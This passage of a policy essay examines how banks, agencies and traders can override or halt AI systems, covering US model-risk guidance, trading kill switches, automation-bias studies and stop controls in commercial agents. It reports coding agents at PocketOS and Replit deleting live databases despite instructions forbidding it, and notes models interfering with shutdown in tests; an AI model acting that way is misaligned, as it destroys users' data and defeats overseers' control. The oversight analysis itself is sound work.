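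The 2026 guidance no longer includes the part that dealt most directly with a buyer's control. It does discuss "overlays", which are adjustments that a bank makes to a whole set of model outputs, such as adding 10% to every forecast loss because the economy has worsened. But it doesn't discuss a loan officer who disagrees with one score, or what the bank might learn from counting such disagreements.

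As part of the revision, the OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk management, its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks. Banks may still follow all of these documents, and which practices they keep will be useful evidence of how much they valued them for their own sake.

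The regulators' promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance repeats what they told examiners in rules adopted in 2021, which SR 26-2 cites in a footnote. The same footnote keeps the exception for unlawful or unsafe practice.

The exclusion of newer AI matters more for control. The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving", and said a bank's own risk management should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance does not cover. The guidance still covers older kinds of machine learning. It therefore applies to a bank's statistical credit score but not to the agent that reads the score, writes to the applicant and closes the file, even though the agent can do more harm on its own.

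An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that this leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI on their own. But in October 2025 a bank lobby group, the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA, 2025), had told the White House's science office that the principles in the guidance on models and on suppliers should apply to banks' AI, and had asked regulators to clarify how. It wanted modest changes rather than a wholesale rewrite.

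A fair defence of the exclusion is that validation, as bank regulators describe it, suits agents badly. It compares a model's estimates with what later happened, which works well for a forecast of defaults, but an agent that writes letters and issues refunds may produce no single number to check. A bank that validated an agent this way could have ended up with a lot of paperwork and little idea whether the agent was safe. But the regulators could have left out the validation methods and still told banks to work out how to stop an agent, which requires no new science.

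In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They don't appear to have published it by early December 2026, so only its broad topics are known. The request would not require banks to change anything, but the answers could show how many banks can interrupt the AI agents they already use.

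### What still applies when a bank buys an agent

A bank might buy an agent to handle disputed debit card payments. The agent would read the customer's complaint, check the records, decide whether the payment was genuine, and either refund the money or close the case. SR 26-2 does not cover such an agent, but several other rules do.

Ordinary consumer law is the firmest of these. US law gives banks deadlines for investigating disputed debit card payments and requires them to correct the errors they find. These duties apply whether a person or an AI agent investigates. If an agent closes thousands of valid disputes, the bank is breaking the law, so it has an obvious reason to want a way to stop the agent and reopen the cases, though the law doesn't specify how it should do this.

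The ban on unsafe or unsound practices also remains, though two of the three agencies, the OCC and the FDIC, have just narrowed it through a joint rule that took effect on 2 November 2026. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) explains that a practice is now unsafe or unsound only if it departs from prudent standards and either has materially harmed the bank's financial condition, would probably do so if it continued, or puts the federal deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss. Examiners can step in earlier by issuing "matters requiring attention", which are formal notices telling a bank to fix something, but they must still show that material financial harm is reasonably foreseeable or that the bank has broken the law.

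This could leave examiners unable to make a large bank fix a badly controlled agent. Suppose the disputes agent wrongly rejects 5,000 claims averaging $80 each. The $400,000 total matters a great deal to the customers but hardly affects a bank with $50 billion in assets. An examiner who finds that nobody can halt the agent, but who cannot yet point to a violation, may be limited to an informal observation. As PwC describes the rule, a bank does not have to act on an observation or even show it to its board.

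Examiners have more room to act once the agent has broken the law. The OCC has proposed to reserve formal notices for substantive violations, which could include those that harm customers or require more than minimal repayments. The Federal Reserve has issued no such rule, so the same agent could lead to a formal notice at one bank and an informal remark at another. Formal notices had already begun to fall sharply, and PwC expects the new rule to make that decline last. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop the higher bar, arguing that it could obstruct oversight of risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

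Joint guidance from 2023 covers a bank's relationship with a supplier, from planning and due diligence through the contract and monitoring to termination. Under it, banks should consider how they would end the relationship, whether by moving to another supplier, doing the work themselves or giving up the activity. For the disputes agent, this means the bank should know before it signs how its staff would handle claims if the contract ended. Like OMB's memo, the guidance gives far more attention to discontinuing use than to halting it.

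That text is also due to be replaced. In September 2026 the three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed a version they described as less process-driven. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes it as friendlier to bank partnerships with technology firms, but notes that it keeps recommended practices for each stage of the relationship and that banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities. The agencies have extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The final version will be non-binding, like the current one.

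Liability probably matters most, because a bank that has to repay customers for its supplier's mistakes will want to limit them. A stop control is one of the cheaper ways to do that.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, seven months after SR 26-2, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI. Of the US bank documents, this framework comes closest to mentioning a halt. It focuses mainly on generative and agentic systems because SR 26-2 already deals with older models. The OCC drafted it with the help of AI, had a human review and approve the text, and expects to update it regularly.

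The framework ranks risk more by what could go wrong and how much the software is allowed to do alone than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. This is a better starting point for control than SR 26-2, which leaves out simple rule-based software.

It distinguishes two kinds of human involvement. With a human *in* the loop, someone reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a human *on* the loop, the agent acts by itself while someone monitors it with "authority and practical ability to intervene", in the words of Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). That wording covers both things the claims agency lacked, which were permission to intervene and the means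 to do it. The choice between the two kinds depends on factors such as how much harm a mistake could do, how easily the bank could undo it and how many actions the agent takes.

The framework also covers how to respond to failures. A bank might record in advance when a human should review an agent's work and when the agent should be suspended. For agents that can do more damage, it might document and test how it would detect and contain a failure, suspend the agent, continue by other means and repair the harm. The disputes bank could run a drill in which it suspends the agent and times how long staff take to pick up its open cases.

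All of these sentences use "may" or "could". Morrison Foerster emphasises that the framework creates no expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. The framework also applies only to banks that the OCC examines. Still, a bank that knows an examiner may ask who can suspend its agent has a reason to prepare an answer, and perhaps to get one from its supplier. Examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

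State supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, have been doing similar work. In September 2026, their umbrella group published its own set of questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Its members can choose whether to use it.

### How Britain and Canada deal with a failing model

Some supervisors outside the United States have kept more of what the 2011 guidance contained. Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied model risk principles to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The principles include restrictions on a model's use when validation finds serious flaws or its performance falls well short, which can include a ban on using it for some purposes.

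Canada's banking supervisor finished a guideline, E-23, in September 2025. It takes effect in May 2027, covers insurers as well as banks, and explicitly includes AI. It treats decommissioning as a stage in every model's life, so institutions have to plan how to retire a model as well as how to launch it. In late 2025, Singapore's central bank consulted on broader guidelines that would also cover AI agents.

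The British and Canadian provisions concern withdrawing or restricting a model, and neither specifies how quickly the bank with the disputes agent must be able to interrupt a running job. They show that a supervisor can bring AI within model guidance before the technology settles, although the US agencies chose to wait.

### How the trading rules stop an order

Stock market rules have had to be much more precise. In the United States, a firm must be a registered broker or go through one to send orders to an exchange. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which requires brokers to run automatic checks on orders before they reach the exchange. Most of the rule applied from July 2011.

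When an algorithm sends an order for, say, 50,000 shares to the broker's system, the system compares it with limits the broker set in advance before letting it through. The rule requires these controls to reject orders that would take a customer past its credit limit, or the broker past its own capital limit. They must also catch orders that look like mistakes, either because the price or size is far outside the normal range or because they seem to be repeats of the same order.

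The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the gate. It may buy the software from an independent supplier, but the customer whose orders pass through the gate cannot run it. This is an unusually clear case of a rule on users creating demand for a control, because a broker that buys a product whose limits it cannot set and change itself is in breach. The broker must also review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

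The rule mainly requires a fail-safe gate that closes by itself. It does not use the words "kill switch", and a person who decides that an algorithm has gone wrong needs some further way to stop it.

Since January 2018, EU technical standards have required any firm that trades by algorithm to have *kill functionality*, the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to. The firm must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm, trader or client behind it, which lets it stop one faulty strategy without shutting down everything else. Its compliance staff must have direct access to the kill functionality or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

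Cancelling an algorithm's outstanding orders does not undo the trades it has already made. Suppose an algorithm has placed orders to buy 10,000 shares and has already bought 4,000 of them. The kill functionality cancels the orders for the other 6,000, but the firm still owns the 4,000 and will have to sell them at whatever price it can get. The algorithm could also send a new order a moment later unless someone disables it.

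Other parts of the same standards deal with that gap. Firms must limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. The system must automatically disable an algorithm that reaches the limit until a designated staff member turns it back on. Firms must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of the event. A firm that buys its trading software remains fully responsible for these duties and must know enough about the product to meet them, so it has to settle these points with the seller.

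No rule on AI in government or banking is nearly this detailed. Detailed rules were easier to write for markets because an order is simple and standardised, so a system can count, trace and cancel it. A payments agent's letters, refunds and changes to files are much harder to list.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's October 2013 order against the firm describes in unusual detail how this happened.

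To prepare for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it, so it was still on the eighth server.

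When the market opened at 9:30, orders carrying the flag reached that server and triggered the old function. Power Peg was designed to keep sending small orders until they had filled the customer's larger one. But years earlier Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares, without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders after the customer's order was filled. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares that it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion that it had not meant to sell.

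From about 8 o'clock that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Once trading began, the staff could see that something was wrong but could not identify the cause. They tried to fix the system while it was still running. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and increased the losses.

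The market access rule had been in force for about a year. The SEC found several failures to comply with it:

- The servers had no check comparing the orders going out with the customers' orders coming in.
- Knight had a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not linked it to anything that could block orders.
- The tool for watching the firm's positions relied on a person noticing a problem, and it ran late during the surge.
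- Staff had no written procedures for responding to a serious malfunction, including when to disconnect a system from the market.

The first two are missing fail-safes, while the fourth is about halting. Knight could presumably have physically cut off its servers at any time, since it owned them, but it had no instruction telling someone to do so after two minutes without first finding the cause. Such an instruction would have cost little. An EU-style button would have helped only if somebody had pressed it early and also disabled the servers, because Power Peg was constantly sending new orders and most of the damage came from completed trades. The EU's later limit on repeated executions is better suited to this kind of failure.

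In the first case the SEC brought under the rule, Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The loss was about 38 times the penalty. Within days of the loss, Knight had to raise $400 million from outside investors to survive, and in 2013 it merged with a competitor, Getco.

### Controls that firms had before the rules

Many firms could stop their orders before anyone required it. Brokers had a strong reason to check the orders they sent to an exchange, because they had to pay for a customer's trades if the customer could not. In April 2010, before the SEC adopted its rule and years before the EU standards, a working group of the Futures Industry Association recommended that exchanges offer a "kill button" that would cancel a firm's open orders and block new ones. The EU's definition of kill functionality covers only cancelling orders,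 not blocking new ones.

But brokers applied these checks unevenly, and competition discouraged them. Each check takes a little time, and for some traders a few thousandths of a second decide whether a strategy makes money. Some brokers therefore sold "naked" access, in which the customer's orders went straight to the exchange under the broker's name without prior checks. When the SEC proposed its rule, which later ended naked access, it cited an estimate by the consultancy Aite Group that such access accounted for 38% of daily trading in US shares. This single estimate may be rough, but even half that share would have been a large amount of unchecked trading.

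Interviews by staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, published in October 2012, also suggest that firms' own precautions had left gaps. Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms and all of the exchanges they interviewed had had at least one algorithm go out of control. The sample was small, but it suggests that Knight was unusual mainly in the size of its loss.

The trading rules made an existing stop control universal among brokers, which removed the advantage of firms that went without it. Knight's collapse then helped spread such controls without a new rule. That autumn, an industry group proposed to the SEC that exchanges should provide kill switches, and several exchanges later offered them.

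### Enforcement since Knight

The SEC has enforced the market access rule repeatedly, and the later cases mostly involve firms whose controls existed but had little effect. In 2015 Goldman Sachs paid $7 million over a 2013 error in which its system sent about 16,000 wrongly priced options orders soon after the market opened. Exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades, but Goldman still lost about $38 million.

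Merrill Lynch paid a $12.5 million penalty in 2016 because it had set some of its limits on order size so high that they could hardly ever block an order. For one stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day, the limit was 5 million shares per order. An auditor who checked only that the limit existed could have missed the problem.

European regulators have brought a larger case, against Citigroup. On 2 May 2022 a trader in its London office meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

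In May 2024 two UK regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total, and Germany's regulator fined its European arm about €13 million. The cancellation kept more than 99% of the $189 billion off the market, but the regulators were mainly concerned with what happened before it. The firm had no hard limit that would have rejected the whole basket, and the trader had been able to dismiss a list of 711 warnings without scrolling down to read them all.

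## Whether the required control works when someone uses it

Citigroup's 711 warnings appeared when they should have, and the trader dismissed them. Rules that rely on human oversight can fail in the same way. A caseworker may have an override screen, the authority to use it and some training, yet still approve most of the system's mistakes.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan made the fullest case against these rules in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. He argued that none of these approaches gives much protection.

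An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by paying someone to click "approve". Discretion helps only if people can tell which outputs are wrong. Green found that they mostly can't, and that they accept bad advice and reject good advice. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which put more people in detention. The policies that call for meaningful input don't define it, and the explanations they recommend can make people trust wrong outputs more.

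Green thinks the task itself is badly designed. A government usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its errors. Catching those errors can be harder than making the prediction.

Green also argued that oversight rules make poor systems look acceptable and shift the blame to junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who has said that the system is wrong 96% of the time. Green would hold the people who chose to use the system responsible.

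Green's argument is about override, because he defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. It hardly affects the case for being able to halt or discontinue a system. He says that officials who don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. He would probably rate OMB's duty to discontinue above its oversight practice.

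Many of the experiments behind this pessimism arguably tested people unlike those who would use the control. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies of automation bias. Several that found the bias had paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did work like their own, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Trained caseworkers might therefore do better than Green expects.

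### What experts do with wrong advice

Newer experiments support this reply only in part. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 physicians working in dermatology. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

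The important cases for oversight are the 48 in which the physician was right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 65% of them. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. These groups are small, and the sources may have looked most convincing on the hardest questions. Still, a seller that adds citations to help caseworkers check an answer could also make the AI's wrong answers more persuasive.

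Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of such training, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers gave some of them, chosen at random, advice with serious errors inserted, and those physicians scored significantly lower than the others.

Other experiments found very different rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether a measurement was above or below a 25% threshold, first alone and then with AI advice. Across 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected a mistake after good advice 29 times. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a much larger effect in an older study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms. When the suggested category was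 wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers, and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The radiologists had reason to trust the suggestions because the first ten had all been correct.

Military cadets switched to wrong AI answers less often than members of the public did. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seconds, then showed them advice and let them reconsider. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. These percentages include trials where the advice was right. Counting only trials where it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%. The public sample took the test three years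 earlier, so the academy's training may not explain the whole difference.

In the dermatology, pathology and aircraft experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. Green mentions this as one of the more promising ways to improve oversight. The claims agency could copy it by hiding the risk score until the caseworker has recorded a view, although this would take up some of the time the score was supposed to save.

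### Overseers and discriminatory advice

Lawmakers also expect overseers to catch discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually large experiment on this by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants repeatedly chose which of two applicants to hire for an arithmetic task or lend money to. The researchers had already measured how 500 real people performed in those roles, so they could check the choices against results.

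Some participants had no AI. Others had a generic AI, built for accuracy, which favoured men and Germans. A third group had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. Participants followed the two AIs equally often and rated them equally fair, although the researchers had told them which kind they were using.

Participants often overrode the AI. Their choices matched even its strongest recommendations only 55% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had ignored it completely. But the generic AI still shifted choices towards German applicants, and among male participants it turned a preference for women into a preference for men. The frequent overrides didn't improve the choices either. Bankers with the generic AI got back about 110 points on each 100-point loan, almost the same as bankers without any AI, and would have got 120 by always taking its advice.

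These professionals overrode the AI very often, but they gained nothing by it and let some of the discrimination through. This suggests that a high override rate is not proof of good oversight, although the task was artificial and a real recruiter would know more about the job.

In follow-up interviews, participants said they needed clearer guidance on when to override, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends giving them that guidance and data on their own performance. In 2011, US regulators similarly asked banks to record overrides and track how they turned out.

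### One caseworker and 200 cases

A heavier workload could make all of this worse. In an example with invented numbers, the claims agency's system makes 200 decisions a day and gets 5% of them (ten) wrong. A caseworker with 50 cases a day catches 80% of the mistakes, one with 100 cases catches 60%, and one with 200 cases catches 30%. Caseworkers also wrongly change 2% of the correct decisions, whatever their workload.

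| Caseworkers | Cases each | Minutes per case | Mistakes caught | Mistakes missed | Correct decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 100 | 4.8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 50 | 9.6 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

With one caseworker, the agency ends up with eleven wrong decisions, one more than if nobody had checked. An auditor might not notice, because seven overrides a day in the log looks like careful work. The auditor would have to check how those cases turned out to learn that four of the seven overrides were mistakes.

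Hiring a second caseworker lowers the total to eight. If the agency instead kept one caseworker and got the seller to halve the system's error rate, the total would be about seven. With these numbers, Green's advice to fix the algorithm is at least as good as adding oversight, and possibly cheaper.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If caseworkers never overturned a correct decision, even one of them would reduce the mistakes from ten to seven. The evidence on workload is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data and corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. In the pathology study, time pressure made the experts' errors larger but didn't make them give in to wrong advice more often.

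### Testing the overseers before deployment

An agency could replace these invented numbers with its own. Green proposes requiring agencies to do this before they use an algorithm for a high-stakes decision. Developers would first study how ordinary people work with the algorithm, which is quick and cheap, and then study how the agency's own staff work with it. The agency would publish the results with its reasons for using the algorithm, and an elected body or a public consultation would have to approve them. The agency would then keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm.

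The claims agency could run a simple version by putting old claims with known outcomes into a normal day's queue, including fifty that the system got wrong, and counting how many of those fifty the caseworkers catch. If they catch fifteen, the agency has learned that its caseworkers missed most of these errors, which it could not have learned from a policy document. Caseworkers who know about the test will probably try harder than usual, so the agency should repeat it later without warning.

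Green found no policy in 2021 that required tests of this kind. OMB's memo now requires agencies to test the AI and train its operators, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act warns about automation bias, but neither specifically requires measuring how many errors the overseers catch. That seems a serious omission, given how much the rates vary between experiments. Requiring public approval for every system is harder to justify, since it could take months, and Green himself would limit it to high-stakes uses. He also points out that good test results would not make an unjust system just, since facial recognition expands surveillance even when perfectly supervised.

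### How courts recognise nominal review

European courts have had to decide when a person's review counts as human involvement in a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. Where an exception applies, such as explicit consent, the organisation must usually still offer a human review and a chance to contest the decision. It can avoid these duties by involving a person from the start, which gives it a reason to involve one in name only. In 2018, European data protection authorities warned that the person's role must be more than "a token gesture".

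In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose information had led a lender to refuse a woman a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court was also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

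The Court looked at how much weight the score carried, and the presence of a bank employee was not decisive. An EU claims agency therefore could not rely on a policy that caseworkers make the decisions if, in practice, they reject nearly everyone with a bad score.

Two Dutch courts looked more closely at the reviewers in rulings on Uber, which had closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its software only flagged the drivers, and two members of a specialist team had to agree before it closed an account. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this in March 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not spoken to the drivers first, and it had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.

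A buyer should keep evidence of what reviewers examined and why they agreed, because two signatures prove very little. The appeal ruling, like OPM's hiring memo, gives the buyer a reason to want software that shows the underlying record.

But the courts asked whether a person really made the decision, not whether the person made it any better. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who rejected nearly half of the AI's strongest recommendations, would probably pass the legal test easily.

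### What commercial agents offer as a stop

A stop control should be easier to check than a person's judgement, because someone can press it and time the response, but there is little public evidence that anyone does this. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used AI agents as of the end of 2025 and found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them.

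Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n can run by themselves but had no documented stop option. The last three are business products that an organisation might buy to handle its paperwork. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to step in until the task was finished.

Some business platforms only let a customer stop all its agents at once or withdraw them from service. On such a platform, a supervisor at the claims agency who wanted to stop wrongful suspensions would also have to stop the agents that pay new claims. She might reasonably hesitate, and the suspensions would continue in the meantime. A control that stops one agent, or one type of action, is much easier to use early.

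People also have to notice that something is wrong. For 12 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found either no monitoring of usage or only a notice when the customer reached a usage limit.

They did not test the agents, and only four of the companies sent substantive comments. Some agents may therefore have a stop control that isn't documented, and some documented controls may not work in the middle of a task. The findings are also almost a year old, so the products may have changed. US agencies reported a finished fail-safe for fewer than a third of the high-impact federal uses for which they gave an answer.

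Some AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so a stop that relies on the model's cooperation offers less protection than one that cuts off its access.

### When nobody is available to oversee

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in Washington that his agency lacked the resources for a human in the loop. He called the practice "untenable" after cuts to staff and contracts, and said he wanted AI tools to do the work and report back.

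Will reported that Rojas would give agents minimal privileges and a minimal role. He would let them run without a person only where the agency had a very good risk management framework, had analysed its networks and had isolated part of them. He also wanted continuous monitoring and better products from vendors. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, told the same conference that he favoured keeping humans in the loop.

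Rojas has a point, because a rushed caseworker with 200 cases may improve safety less than a strict limit on what the agent can do. If the claims agent could only propose suspensions, or could suspend no more than ten payments a day, its mistakes would do less damage while nobody was watching.

But his conditions come from computer security and suit some risks better than others. Network monitoring can reveal an intruder or an agent that opens files it shouldn't. If an agent with valid credentials suspends the wrong person's benefits, though, the network activity looks the same as for a correct suspension, so someone still has to review the claim to catch the error.

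Rojas was speaking about government IT in general. OMB still requires an agency that has lost its overseers to have a waiver or stop using a high-impact system, even if the agency bought the system to replace them.

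## Reasons buyers want control when no rule requires it

A rule requires the Agriculture Department to oversee its high-impact AI, but most private companies have no such rule for the software that runs their ordinary business. OMB's memo doesn't cover a firm that lets an AI agent manage its databases, and the EU AI Act would probably not treat that use as high-risk. The firm may still want to override or halt the agent, because the agent's mistakes could cost the firm money, lead to lawsuits or leave it dependent on the seller.

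These worries are real, but they don't always lead buyers to want a stop control. When AI agents have destroyed a company's data, the company mostly lacked limits on what the agent could do. In the best-documented fight by a buyer for control, the Pentagon disputed the AI company Anthropic's restrictions on how the Pentagon could use its AI.

### Losses that a control could have prevented

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and tracking vehicles. On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backups in nine seconds. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some customers could not operate without the software.

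The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

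Once the agent ignored that instruction, nothing else stopped it. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Railway let a single command wipe a volume without asking for confirmation. The agent's access token, a kind of password for software, worked on the live system as well as the test copy. The backups were on the same volume as the original data.

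The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. PocketOS had to start rebuilding records by hand. Railway's chief executive later helped restore data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).

A stop button would have been almost useless here, because nobody could have noticed the mistake and pressed it within nine seconds. A token that only worked on the test copy would have prevented the loss. If Railway had held deleted volumes for a day before erasing them, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion. Both controls work without anyone watching, so they are closer to a fail-safe than to a halt. PocketOS would have had to get that delay from Railway, its hosting company, which had not sold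 it the AI.

In an earlier case, in July 2025, Replit's coding agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies while the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out (Fortune, 2025). Replit sells the agent together with the platform it runs on. Lemkin had instructed the agent not to change the live system, but it was still able to do so.

After this embarrassing failure, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun to separate test databases from live ones automatically and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code. Both changes put limits in the software around the model, so they don't depend on the agent following instructions.

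These cases suggest that buyers want control after a loss, as Knight Capital presumably did after its trading losses. They are weaker evidence about what buyers ask for beforehand. PocketOS was already using an agent with broad access, and Railway had been promoting coding agents to its customers. A company that has never had such an accident may reasonably think the risk is small, or may not think about it at all.

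A buyer's own losses also leave out the harm to other people. PocketOS lost records and working time, but the car rental companies lost access to their bookings. At the claims agency, a wrongful suspension mostly harms the claimant. A buyer that counts only its own losses will want less control over the AI than the people affected would want it to have.

### Having to answer for what an AI does

Negligence and contract law make buyers bear some of the harm their AI does to others, though neither mentions AI or stop controls. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, because its website chatbot had wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after flying. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found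 that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

That sum is too small to make an airline redesign anything, but a chatbot can give many customers the same wrong answer. Giving it to 10,000 customers could have cost C$6.5 million. An airline facing that bill would want to take the chatbot offline quickly, even if no regulator had asked whether it could.

In a negligence case, a court broadly asks whether the defendant owed the other person a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and thereby caused harm that the law compensates. Leaving out a cheap precaution can be enough to show that the defendant fell short. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in which leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

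Suppose a stop control for a delivery company's dispatch agent costs $20,000 a year. Each year there is a 2% chance that the agent will go wrong and do $3 million of damage to other people's property, and the control would cut that damage to $500,000. On average, the control prevents $50,000 of harm a year, which is more than it costs, so under Hand's formula the company should have it. Courts rarely apply the formula with actual figures, and they often refuse compensation for purely financial losses between strangers. The formula still helps explain why a company with no way to stop a dangerous agent would be in a weak position in court.

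Taking care is often no defence to a breach of contract. If a company promises to deliver 500 parts by Friday and its AI agent cancels the shipment, the company has usually broken its promise, however carefully it supervised the agent. A stop control helps only by limiting how many promises the agent breaks. Under a uniform law that nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can also form new contracts, even if no person reviewed what they did. A company whose purchasing agent orders 5,000 tyres instead of 50 may have to pay for them all, unless the supplier should have spotted the error.

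Software contracts commonly cap the losses a buyer can recover from the seller, often at about a year's fees. If an agent's mistake costs the buyer $2 million and the cap is $60,000, the buyer must absorb the other $1.94 million. This gives it a strong reason to want control over the agent, and perhaps an even stronger one to negotiate a higher cap.

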